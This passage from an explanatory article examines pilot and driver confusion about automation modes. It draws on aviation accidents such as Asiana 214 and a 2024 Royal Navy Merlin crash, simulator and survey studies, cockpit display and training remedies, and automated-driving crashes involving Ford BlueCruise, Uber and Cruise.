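HOLD suits flight level change because the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose, so the autothrottle can leave the thrust alone. Once the pilot had disconnected the autopilot, neither system was controlling the speed.

At 500 feet the airspeed was 137 knots, the target, but it was falling quickly because the engines were still at idle. The aircraft was also descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the right path. The crew noticed the low speed and low path at about 200 feet but did not begin to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away. The speed fell to about 103 knots.

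The pilot flying believed the autothrottle would keep the speed from falling too low, which was a reasonable belief in most of the 777's modes. The autothrottle could switch itself on to prevent a dangerous loss of speed, but not in HOLD. The pilot's actions would have been safe with the autothrottle in its usual speed mode, so this closely fits the definition of a mode error.

The Asiana and Turkish Airlines crews both expected the automation to control the speed while the engines were at idle. On the Turkish Airlines flight, at Amsterdam, a false height reading had triggered the mode change. On Asiana 214, the pilot's inputs caused the change and no sensor was wrong, so comparing the sensors would not have helped.

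### The Merlin helicopter, 2024: healthy engines that looked failed

On 4 September 2024, a Royal Navy Merlin helicopter crashed into the English Channel during night training with the aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth, killing one of its two pilots. Britain's Defence Safety Authority published its investigation in 2026. The crew had shut down two working engines, according to the British news site UKNIP.

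The Merlin's three engines together drive the rotor. A diaphragm in the fuel system of engine 2 failed, causing the engine to produce too much power. The automatic controls responded as intended by reducing the power of engines 1 and 3. If the rotor needs a fixed total, extra power from one engine means less from the other two. The crew concluded from the cockpit indications that engines 1 and 3 had failed, but the only faulty engine was engine 2, which was producing the most power.

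LBC's *Royal Navy pilot, 31, died in helicopter crash* reports that the crew had no indication of which engine had the problem. The handling pilot said three times within 21 seconds that they were flying on one engine, and nobody formally challenged this. The commander sent a distress call reporting a double engine failure, and the crew turned towards the ship for a running landing, in which a helicopter touches down while still moving forward. The investigators concluded that the landing would "almost certainly" have succeeded.

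About 70 seconds into the emergency, the commander raised the idea of shutting down the two engines the crew believed had failed. Someone then moved both switches straight from "FLIGHT" to "OFF", without the confirmation from a second crew member that Merlin procedures require. This left only the faulty engine, which reached its overspeed limit and shut down automatically. Attempts to restart the engines failed. Three minutes after the diaphragm broke, the helicopter hit the sea at about 62 knots, descending at almost 2,000 feet per minute.

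The published accounts don't use the term "mode confusion" or say whether the engine controls had a separate mode for this situation. But the crew misunderstood what the automation was doing. They mistook a correct automatic response for a fault, and their attempt to deal with that fault removed the power they needed. Before the shutdown, the automation was compensating for the failure well enough for the helicopter to keep flying.

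The investigators also found that loss of practised skill had very likely weakened the crew's response. Both pilots needed to requalify for deck landings. In Mondaq's *Defence Safety Authority Report Into Merlin Mk4 Crash Identifies Chain Of Failures*, the law firm representing the dead pilot's family lists warning systems, diagnosis, training and decision-making among the problems the inquiry identified.

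### Is this just pilot error under another name?

A sceptic could call "mode confusion" a euphemism for inattention. Woods and Sarter heard similar objections from designers, who said that the system had "performed as designed" or that the crew's behavior was erratic. They also quote a 1997 paper that attributed crashes of "trouble free aircraft" to "clear misuse of automation".

The accidents above give this view some support. The Asiana pilots could have saved their aircraft by reading the airspeed, even without knowing the autothrottle's mode. The Merlin crew skipped a check designed to keep crews from shutting down a working engine. Blaming a crash on a false belief is also circular if the crash is the only evidence that the crew held that belief.

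Woods and Sarter describe these events as breakdowns in coordination between people and machines, rather than as the result of human error or too much automation. They argue that nobody can judge the performance of one separately from the other. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, had likewise blamed inappropriate feedback and interaction rather than "overautomation". Woods and Sarter also warn about hindsight, because an investigator who knows how the flight ended can easily pick out the one indication that mattered, while the crew saw it among many others without knowing which was important.

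The strongest evidence for this reply is that different crews make similar errors. Joshi and colleagues cite an Australian survey in which a large majority of pilots said they had selected a wrong mode by accident. Individual carelessness is a poor explanation if most members of a trained profession make the same kind of mistake.

The diagnosis also affects the remedy. Treating the Strasbourg crash as only a careless entry leads to telling pilots to take more care, while the next crew gets the same display. If the display contributed, the manufacturer can change it, as Airbus did. However, the term "coordination breakdown" can be as vague as "pilot error", because it could describe almost any accident with a computer on board. It is useful when investigators can identify the false belief and the feature of the design or training that encouraged it.

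The NTSB's probable cause for the Asiana 214 crash begins with the crew's mismanagement of the descent and includes the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and the late decision to abandon the landing. The contributing factors include the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The Merlin inquiry's 44 recommendations likewise cover pilot training and cockpit warnings.

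## How often do pilots misjudge the mode, and do displays and training help?

Airline pilots report being confused or surprised by the automation two or three times a year, usually without harm. Simulator studies find errors about the mode far more often, because researchers can check what pilots notice and understand even when nothing goes wrong. These studies also help researchers judge remedies, because a more conspicuous display can help a pilot who did not look at the mode, but not one who looked and did not understand it.

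### What pilots miss in simulators

In the early 1990s, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated Boeing 737-300 from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen already flew this aircraft and six were finishing their training on it. The researchers gave them tasks that other pilots had found difficult, and asked them questions when the workload was low.

Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. Less common situations exposed more gaps:

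| Task or question | Result |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots | 16 of 20 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predict the two autothrottle modes that the annunciator shows during take-off | 5 named both, 12 named one and 3 named neither |
| Cancel the approach mode once it is following the radio beams to the runway | 3 knew all three ways and 7 knew none |
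| Give the height at which the go-around mode becomes available | 5 of 20 knew it |

The first result matters because below 64 knots the autothrottle keeps driving the thrust levers towards take-off power, so if a pilot pulled them back and let go, they would advance again. When the researchers asked about the autothrottle directly, three of the 16 realized they had left out a step. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back "just in case", which might well work.

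These pilots were describing a procedure rather than carrying it out. The sample was also small, so the 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 20 is wide, from about 56% to 94%. Because the study deliberately tested weak points, its percentages don't estimate error rates on ordinary flights. It does show that pilots can fly an aircraft competently for years with large gaps in their knowledge of its modes.

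#### Looking without understanding

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens later used eye tracking to find out whether pilots fail to look at the mode display or fail to understand it. They published the results in 2007, but Mumaw had already described the experiment in *What's it doing now?* (2000). Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines each flew a one-hour simulation of a flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. At several points the researchers made the mode display show a false mode or put the automation in an unsuitable mode, and they tested the pilots' knowledge after the flight.

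One of these tests involved vertical navigation, or VNAV, the function that flies the programmed heights and speeds. VNAV has several submodes, including one that follows the calculated descent path and another that holds the current altitude. The researchers put the aircraft in the altitude-holding submode during the cruise, so it would not start down at the programmed point. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that only four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right submode in time. Nine of the other 16 had looked at the annunciator when it showed the wrong submode and done nothing. Many were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

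More than half of the pilots who failed this test had therefore seen the information they needed, so a brighter annunciator could have helped at most the other seven.

Eye tracking can't show what a pilot is thinking. Mumaw and Billman point out that pilots sometimes look at one thing while thinking about another, and that they can notice a change in their peripheral vision. They suggest treating the right corrective action as the best evidence that a pilot was aware of the mode, and using eye tracking to help locate the failure when the pilot doesn't take it.

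#### Where the "30–40%" comes from

A widely quoted figure is that pilots fail to detect 30–40% of the mode changes shown on the annunciator. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, quotes it from a 2004 paper by two Boeing researchers, Boorman and Mumaw. The passage attributes the number to "Boeing research" but doesn't identify the study, describe the sample or define "undetected". The number may come from the 747-400 experiment, since Boeing took part and Mumaw worked on it, but this is a guess. The figure is plausible, but it deserves less weight than the smaller studies because its method is unknown.

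The displays described in the quotation briefly drew a green box around each new mode, so pilots missed these changes despite the highlighting. Similarly, in a 1995 simulator experiment also cited by Rosenkrans, researchers caused vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The annunciator showed every change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended path.

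### What pilots remember

Surveys cover ordinary flying, which simulator studies don't, but they miss any confusion that the pilot never discovered or has since forgotten. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, analyzed questionnaires from 200 Dutch airline pilots, who were asked to recall the last time the automation's behavior or mode had puzzled them. From the answers, the researchers estimated about three automation surprises per pilot per year.

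In the survey reported in De Boer and Hurts's *Automation surprise*, about 90% of the surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one led to damage. The paper reports that once every one to three years, a pilot can expect a surprise serious enough to report. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience and during duty periods longer than eight hours.

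The pilots named a system malfunction as a cause in 63% of the events. De Boer and Dekker take this as a sign that the pilots did not understand the system, because aircraft systems are very reliable. That is probably right for many of the events, but the questionnaire can't distinguish a real malfunction from a working system that the pilot did not understand. Both count as automation surprises, whether or not the pilot was wrong about the mode.

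*Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* reports a June 2021 survey of 145 pilots, who reported an average of 2.01 mode confusion events in the previous year (95% confidence interval ±0.40). The same figures are also attributed to another researcher, Joris Field, apparently by mistake.

The average is less precise than it looks, because the pilots chose from ranges:

| Events in the past year | Pilots |
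|---|---|
| None | 48 |
| 1 to 3 | 75 |
| 4 to 6 | 17 |
| 6 to 10 | 3 |
| 10 to 15 | 1 |
| More than 20 | 1 |

Using the middle of each range, and 20 for the last pilot, gives

$$\frac{75 \times 2 + 17 \times 5 + 3 \times 8 + 12.5 + 20}{145} = 2.01,$$

which matches the published average. If every pilot's true number were at the bottom of the chosen range, the average would be about 1.3, and if every number were at the top, about 2.7. Two pilots account for a ninth of all the events, and one of them had also described mode confusion as rare. These answers support little more than the statement that a third of the pilots noticed no mode confusion in that year, and most of the others noticed it one to three times.

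The sample was also mostly Boeing 737 pilots, whom the researchers reached partly through an association for crew at the airline Gol. Airbus pilots reported fewer events than Boeing pilots, but only 12 took part, and the researchers consider the comparison inconclusive.

### What reaches the incident files

Incident reports describe events in more detail than questionnaires do. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched a US database of voluntary reports for events on airline flights in 2012. Of the 558 reports that mentioned automation, 234 described an unexpected action by the automatic flight system. In 149 of these, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed.

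Trippe and Mauro classified the event in each of the 234 reports by what surprised the crew, so mode confusion may have occurred in more than the ten listed under "unexpected mode change". For example, if a wrong mode took the aircraft through its assigned altitude, the event could count as an altitude deviation.

The researchers could identify what triggered the surprise in 213 cases. In 140 of these, the trigger was a pilot's mistake in operating the automation, and just over half of those mistakes happened while the pilots were trying to follow an air traffic control instruction. In about a quarter of the 213 cases, the trigger was the automatic flight system or another technical system. This suggests that some of the malfunctions in the Dutch survey were real, although the reports rarely contained enough information to confirm a fault.

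The reports and the surveys differ most clearly in who noticed the problem:

| Source of the events | Pilots themselves | Alerting system | Air traffic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch survey | 94%, including 5% by the other pilot | 7% | 0% |
| Brazilian survey | 98%, including 17% by the other pilot | 1% | 0% |
| US incident reports | 78% noticed first by the pilots | Not listed separately | 20%, before or at the same time as the pilots |

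Controllers were the first to notice 63% of the course deviations in the US reports. This probably reflects which events pilots choose to report. A pilot who catches a wrong mode in two seconds has little reason to file a report, but has more reason to file one after a controller points out that the aircraft is off course. Errors that the crew failed to catch therefore make up a much larger share of the errors in incident files than of those in ordinary flying.

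The FAA's 2013 review of how airline crews use these systems drew on accidents, incidents and other evidence. It found that mode confusion errors continued to occur and that pilots sometimes relied too much on automation and were reluctant to intervene. Such a review can estimate what share of accidents involved a particular problem, but not how often the problem occurs per flight, because that would require counting the flights on which pilots were confused and nothing happened.

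### Making sense of the figures

Pilots could miss 30–40% of mode changes and still be surprised only three times a year if few of the missed changes led to a surprise. The Dutch pilots flew a median of 28 flights a month, or about 336 a year. If the annunciator changed ten times on each flight, there would be 3,360 mode changes a year, and a pilot would miss between 1,000 and 1,350 of them. Three surprises a year would then be one for every 300 to 450 missed changes.

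The figure of ten changes is an assumption, but any realistic number leads to the same conclusion. Most missed changes do no harm, because the pilot commanded or expected them. Missing the annunciation matters when the automation has done something the pilot neither commanded nor expected, as when the Asiana crew's autothrottle went to HOLD. Pilots get little practice at telling the two cases apart, because the harmless one is much more common.

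The methods agree much better on where pilots have the most trouble, which is with the automation's control of the vertical path. In a survey that Sarter and Woods carried out before their simulator study, 135 of 887 pilots replied, and they reported more surprises with VNAV than with any other topic. In *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, three VNAV submodes had confused pilots most often, and 89% of respondents considered vertical flight combined with speed control the most confusing part of the automation. Unexpected changes in the vertical path were also the largest category in Trippe and Mauro's reports. A low response rate or selective reporting can distort any one of these results, but it is unlikely to produce the same result three times over thirty years.

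### Experience does not guarantee understanding

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested pilots' understanding directly. They described events in which properly working automation had done something unexpected and asked airline pilots to explain why. Each pilot received three of the five events, and the analysis used 178 questionnaires.

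| Event | Pilots whose explanations were all correct |
|---|---|
| The aircraft turned sharply towards the radio beam marking the runway's centre line and flew through it | 83% |
| The aircraft was about to level off when the pilot selected a lower altitude, and it kept climbing | 49% |
| The pilot selected a turn just after take-off, but the aircraft flew straight ahead | 48% |
| The pilot entered a change of runway correctly, but the aircraft did not join the new approach | 29% |
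| The pilot programmed a descent correctly, but the aircraft missed its altitude restrictions | 21% |

Pilots did best on the first event, which can also happen in manual flight. An aircraft that approaches the beam too fast and at too sharp an angle will overshoot it whether the pilot or the automation is flying. In the second event, the automation had already entered a mode for capturing the old altitude and was not responding to a new one, which has no equivalent in manual flight. The last two events depended on calculations in the flight management computer that pilots can't see.

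An unexpected tailwind can cause an aircraft to miss an altitude restriction even if the pilot entered everything correctly. VNAV plans its descent using a wind forecast. If the tailwind pushes the aircraft more than about 150 feet off the planned path, and VNAV can't correct this without going too fast, it changes to a submode that controls speed and stops following the path.

Pilots' conceptions of the automation predicted how well they explained the events. In a statistical model, these conceptions accounted for about 29% of the variation in the number of correct answers, and pilots who considered the flight management system more predictable gave better explanations. Rank, years of flying, flight hours and the source of automation training did not predict how well pilots explained the events, and experience with automated aircraft had no statistically significant effect.

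A system seems more predictable to someone who knows how it works, so pilots' understanding could easily explain their ratings of predictability. This fits the results for the VNAV event, where the pilots who did better rated the system as both more predictable and more complex. It doesn't follow that convincing pilots the system is predictable would make them understand it.

The finding that experience had no effect seems to conflict with both surveys, in which less experienced pilots reported more surprises. But a pilot can avoid surprises without understanding the automation, by using a few familiar modes and switching to a simpler one when something looks odd. Experience teaches these habits well, but it doesn't necessarily prepare a pilot for an unfamiliar situation in which they stop working.

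### Displays that explain the automation

Since 2006, US and European rules for new designs have put more emphasis on how pilots learn of mode changes. FAA guidance described by Rosenkrans recommends an extra signal when an armed mode becomes active, such as a box or flashing text for about ten seconds. This makes sense for an important change, but Boeing's figure of 30–40% comes from displays that already used a green box. A 2001 paper on monitoring found that pilots spent less than 5% of their viewing time on the annunciator, which limits how much a short-lived signal can achieve.

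Boeing researchers have also proposed an experimental design with seven modes for the whole flight, compared with about 25 on a typical airliner by 2004. Its labels, such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN", described what the aircraft would do, and it showed a preview of a newly selected target. A design like this reduces what pilots have to remember, whereas a better annunciator still relies on them to remember what the modes do.

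Redesigning the whole system is expensive, however. Mumaw (2021), in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, writes that a few new designs had removed or reduced pilots' confusion, but that the newest airliners had changed little. Manufacturers want pilots to move between versions of an aircraft under the same licence rating, and they want to avoid certification risk and extra training costs. Mumaw therefore proposes an "interpreter" display that airlines could add to existing aircraft. It would show in simple graphics what the automation is doing and will do next.

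NASA's Langley Research Center has tested similar ideas with pilots in simulators. One system, described in *Increasing Pilots Understanding of Future Automation State*, predicts the aircraft's horizontal and vertical path for the next five minutes from the automation's current state and what it is programmed to do next. A 2020 study, *Evaluation of Onboard System State and Path Awareness Technologies During Transport Operations*, tested a path display called "Automation Does What?" and a second display that showed how the pilots had set up the automation.

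The 747-400 experiment suggests why this approach is promising. The nine pilots who looked at the wrong VNAV submode would have had to remember that it holds altitude. A predicted path could have shown them a level line continuing past the point where the descent should begin. But if the prediction relied on the same faulty sensor as the automation, it could show a plausible path that the aircraft would not follow.

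#### Spoken alerts

Alerting systems detected few of the surprises in the two surveys, partly because in many cases the automation was working as designed and there was no fault to report. If a voice announced every mode change, pilots would hear so many announcements of changes they expected that they might stop listening.

A more selective alert would sound only when the mode conflicts with the state of the aircraft. A US government and industry safety team recommended this in 2003 as one option for new designs. On Asiana 214, such an alert could have warned the crew that the aircraft was slowing while the autothrottle was in a mode that did not control speed. FAA guidance also suggests a sound when the autopilot holds an unusual control input for some time, for instance because of ice on the wings, so that the pilots can take over before it reaches its limits and disconnects. Rosenkrans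 gives no measured effect for either kind of alert.

#### What a trial would need

Because airliner cockpits have changed so little, nobody can yet compare crews in airline service with and without an interpreter display. Such a comparison would not need many pilots. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(s_1^2 + s_2^2)}{(m_1 - m_2)^2}$$

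pilots, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the average numbers of events in the two groups and $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ are their variances. The Brazilian answers give an average of 2 events a year and a variance of about 6. If a display halved both numbers, about 70 pilots in each group, keeping a diary for a year, would probably be enough to show it. Showing that the display prevented accidents would take vastly more flights, because so few of these events do any damage.

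### Training and tutoring software

Practice helps with some errors. In Sarter and Woods's simulator study, five of the six pilots still in training entered a new target without activating a mode to reach it, nine times in all. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots made this mistake, once each. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But the experienced pilots were clearly better on only three of the other tasks, so practice had not given them a general understanding of the system.

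Mumaw gave a possible reason in the slides from 2000. Training for these cockpits taught pilots how to operate the automation but little about why it behaves as it does or when to use each mode. The rest was hard to learn in service, where pilots had no teacher and the aircraft gave them little feedback. Boeing was then preparing training material that would start with a practical task, such as an early descent, and explain the relevant modes and their pitfalls.

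Mauro and colleagues want pilots to know, for each mode, what it controls, where it gets its data, what its target is, and what it will do if it reaches or misses that target. Knowing the data source would have mattered on Turkish Airlines 1951, whose crew did not know that the autothrottle used the left altimeter. Pilots can learn these things without studying the underlying engineering, but they need more than a list of buttons to press.

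Tutoring software could give pilots more practice time than an airline can afford in a full simulator. In 1997 Chappell and colleagues described the VNAV Tutor, a program designed to help pilots with vertical navigation modes. *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* cites the program but gives no effect size. NASA has also used eye tracking to study training in monitoring. *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study* (Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator study that assessed pilots before and after a course on making sense of what they see, rather than just looking at the instruments more often.

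The most common advice to crews is to watch the annunciator and call out each change aloud. About 35% of the Brazilian respondents considered this the best countermeasure. A callout takes almost no effort and gives the second pilot a chance to catch a mistake. It doesn't help if both pilots read the mode correctly but neither knows what the mode will do.

Training is also unlikely to be enough on its own. De Boer and Dekker quote the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a US government and industry group, which wrote of errors with flight management systems that "it has not been possible to mitigate them completely through training". Because so many of the pilots' mistakes began with an instruction from air traffic control, Trippe and Mauro suggest simplifying arrival and approach procedures, which could reduce how much crews have to reprogram when they are busiest.

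### The FAA's October 2026 ruling

A fault on the Boeing 737 MAX can make the vertical navigation (VNAV) function unavailable during certain procedures after a missed approach, when the crew have abandoned a landing and are climbing away. *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in October 2026, a week after the fault delayed certification of the MAX 10, the FAA found no safety concern because the pilots keep full control and the indications are "clear and unambiguous". Boeing gave airlines procedures to use while it developed a permanent software change.

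The stronger of the FAA's two reasons is that the crew keeps full control. Losing a function gives them more work, but it does not oppose their inputs as MCAS did. The other reason, that the indications are clear, is weaker because pilots in simulators have overlooked or misunderstood modes that the annunciator displayed correctly. The period after a missed approach is also demanding, and 23% of the Brazilian pilots chose it as the phase most prone to mode confusion. However, the loss of a whole function should be easier to notice than a change of submode, and a crew who missed it for a while could still fly the aircraft by hand or with simpler modes.

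## What happens in cars, ships and medical devices?

Operators of cars, ships and medical devices make many of the same errors as pilots, but usually with less training and often with less time to react. Most drivers get no more than a few minutes' explanation from a dealer, and a car can reach an obstacle within seconds of the first sign of trouble. Errors in cars can also come from software that estimates whether the driver is paying attention, which played no part in the aviation cases.

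### What drivers think the car is doing

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the driver may do something else until the car signals them to take over. The car steers itself at both levels, so they can feel much the same to the driver.

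Drivers can think assistance is on when it is off, or know it is on but expect too much of it. Road researchers often call both errors mode confusion. *Do I have it?*, a study of whether drivers know which assistance systems their own cars have, applies the term to any misjudgment of what the automation can do.

Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, report a road study in which 16 people drove a modified Volvo on a highway in Gothenburg. Participants could drive manually or use Level 2 or Level 3. A hidden driver in the back seat did the Level 3 driving, so the researchers could test a system that few cars on sale had. Beforehand, the participants heard an explanation like the one a dealer might give. In about 45 minutes of driving, the researchers recorded these events:

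| Event | Times | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off Level 2 by accident, with the brake or accelerator | 6 | 3 |
| Took their hands off the wheel in Level 2, against instructions | 11 | 5 |
| Kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3, where they could let go | 12 | 3 |
| Did not know the mode after Level 3 handed back control | 3 | 3 |

The drivers also tried 19 times to start Level 3 where it wasn't available. The paper puts the number of drivers who did this at four in one place and 15 in another.

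Some of these events are harmless, since a driver who holds the wheel in Level 3 only misses a chance to rest. Two of the 11 hands-off events may not be mode confusion, because the drivers kept their hands hovering near the wheel, apparently to test the system. With only 16 people, the 95% confidence interval for the share who let go of the wheel in Level 2 runs from about 11% to 59%.

The confusion after Level 3 happened only at a driver's first handover, but it is the most worrying result because it could leave a car with nobody steering. Two of the three drivers had been using Level 2 before Level 3 and reasonably expected the car to go back to it, but it went to manual instead.

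Drivers also have trouble noticing that assistance has stopped. In an earlier road study that Kim and colleagues describe, drivers often learned this from the car's speed rather than the display, and some missed an accidental deactivation despite an accompanying sound. Airline crews likewise tend to discover a wrong mode from the aircraft's behavior.

Drivers can also switch off assistance unintentionally by steering. Some partial automation systems allow shared steering, meaning the driver can make small corrections within the lane without deactivating the system, while others deactivate. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, most drivers believe their own car allows shared steering, whether or not it does. If it doesn't, a driver who nudges the wheel to avoid a pothole may think the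 car is still steering afterwards. Shared steering may also encourage drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, since drivers whose cars allow it were 40–48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off. However, the survey did not observe them on the road.

### Two crashes in a hands-free mode

The most detailed recent US investigation is the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). It covers two crashes in early 2024 in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. Both cars were using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which has two modes:

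| | Hands-required | Hands-free |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Any road with suitable lane markings | Mapped highways that Ford has approved |
| Checks on the driver | Steering force and direction of gaze | Direction of gaze |
| Highest cruise speed | 113 mph | 80 mph |

If the driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free mode, BlueCruise switches to hands-required mode. The dashboard shows a different icon for each mode.

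A less visible change happens at 65 mph, above which the cruise control doesn't slow down for a stationary vehicle, meaning one that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this because a sign or a bridge can register as a stopped car at long range, and braking suddenly for no reason is dangerous in fast traffic. As a result, the same hands-free mode will slow for a stopped vehicle at 60 mph, if the detection confidence is high enough, but not at 70 mph. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system, but doesn't mention the 65 mph limit.

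#### A monitor that rated the driver attentive

On the night of 24 February 2024, one of the cars, a Ford, was travelling at 74.7 mph in San Antonio, Texas, when it hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane. The Honda's driver died. Neither the Ford nor its driver had braked or steered away.

The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. A camera on the steering column tracked his gaze, and in the last five seconds he looked ahead three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. During those five seconds the monitoring system rated him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert.

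The system defined distraction as looking away from the road for more than five continuous seconds, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. A driver could therefore repeatedly look at the screen for 4.8 seconds and at the road for 0.2 without getting an alert. That driver would see the road 4% of the time and, at 74.7 mph, travel about 160 metres between glances. The system did alert the San Antonio driver 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, but looking at the road was enough to clear each alert.

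This is an erroneous state inference about the operator. The car's safety depended on an attentive driver, but the software used a poor proxy for attention.

The second crash, in Philadelphia on 3 March, exposed another weakness in the same proxy. The driver, impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone, was driving at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone when she hit two stopped cars, killing two people. The monitor could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the driver's line of sight to the road. Her speed was also in the range where the cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles, and the speed limit was below that range.

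Automatic emergency braking is a separate system on this car and has no 65 mph cut-off. But it acts only when the camera and radar data together give high confidence, and Ford told the investigators it would not expect current systems of this kind to respond in such conditions.

#### Overreliance or confusion?

The NTSB listed the drivers' distraction and overreliance first among the causes of both crashes, along with impairment in the Philadelphia crash. Neither crash is a clear case of confusion about which mode was active. The San Antonio driver correctly told police that BlueCruise was on. Nobody knows what he expected it to do about a stopped car, but he could not have learned about the 65 mph rule from the manual.

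The board wants Ford to add up short distractions over time, to distinguish glances at the road from glances at a phone, and to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active. It also wants cars to report such crashes automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post in an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the investigators. The number of known crashes is a poor guide to how often partial automation contributes to a crash, because reporting is so patchy.

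### Software that lost track of a person

Cars with more automation depend on software to recognize nearby objects and predict how they will move. The software needs a record of an object's past positions to make that prediction, and in two well-documented crashes it lost or discarded that record.

#### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle approached at about 45 mph with an operator in the driver's seat. According to the NTSB summary quoted in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2024), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

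The NTSB's full report explains why. The software predicted an object's movement from its class and its earlier positions, but it discarded the earlier positions whenever the class changed. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The estimate went through these stages:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 to 2.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Stationary, or driving along the next lane |
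| 2.6 | "Bicycle" | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | "Other" | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle" | Fully in the car's path |

The pedestrian was walking steadily across the road the whole time. Uber's software discarded true values that would have shown where she was going, whereas the Mars landers' software had kept false ones.

When the danger became clear 1.2 seconds before impact, the system held back any response for one second, a delay Uber had added to deal with false alarms. The design also did not let the system use emergency braking to reduce the force of a crash, and relied on the operator to do so. She had been looking down at her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

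A correct prediction could have come fairly late and still saved her. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard but possible on a dry road, a car at 45 mph (20.1 metres per second) stops in

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20.1^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 29 \text{ metres},$$

a distance it would otherwise cover in about 1.4 seconds. Even with half a second's delay before the brakes took effect, two seconds' warning would have been enough.

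The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors. The operator was the only backup for software that Uber knew was unfinished.

#### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its lane. It stopped, then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published an outside review with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the review's several timelines into one, from which these events come:

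| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal |
| −4.7 | She stops in the lane next to the taxi's, blocked by oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | A Nissan in that lane hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The taxi's software stops tracking her continuously |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The taxi, at 19.1 mph, commands braking and steering |
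| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph; the software registers a side collision |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops, with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

The second movement depended on two false estimates. First, the collision detector used the wrong position for the pedestrian, partly because the taxi's body hid her from its laser sensors. The software therefore classified the crash as a side collision, and its rule after a side collision was to stop in the outermost lane. A correct classification would have triggered an emergency stop and kept the taxi where it was. Second, the taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the location as a place to stop.

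A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The taxi stopped dragging her when one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others', which the software treated as a problem with the vehicle. Koopman notes that the taxi might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote assistance staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already moving again by then.

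Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact. Koopman objects that the industry promises better reactions than a human's, and points to Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact. The woman landed in the lane at that moment, so the software would have had no time to recognize her before braking. The stronger criticism is that the taxi had been tracking both her and the Nissan and recorded their collision on camera. The taxi would have had another two seconds if it had treated that collision as a hazard.

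They agree about the second movement. Exponent writes that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. According to Koopman, Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so, as with Schiaparelli, the parts worked but the design did not cover the situation. Cruise says it updated the software and filed a recall in November 2023.

#### Cameras in glare

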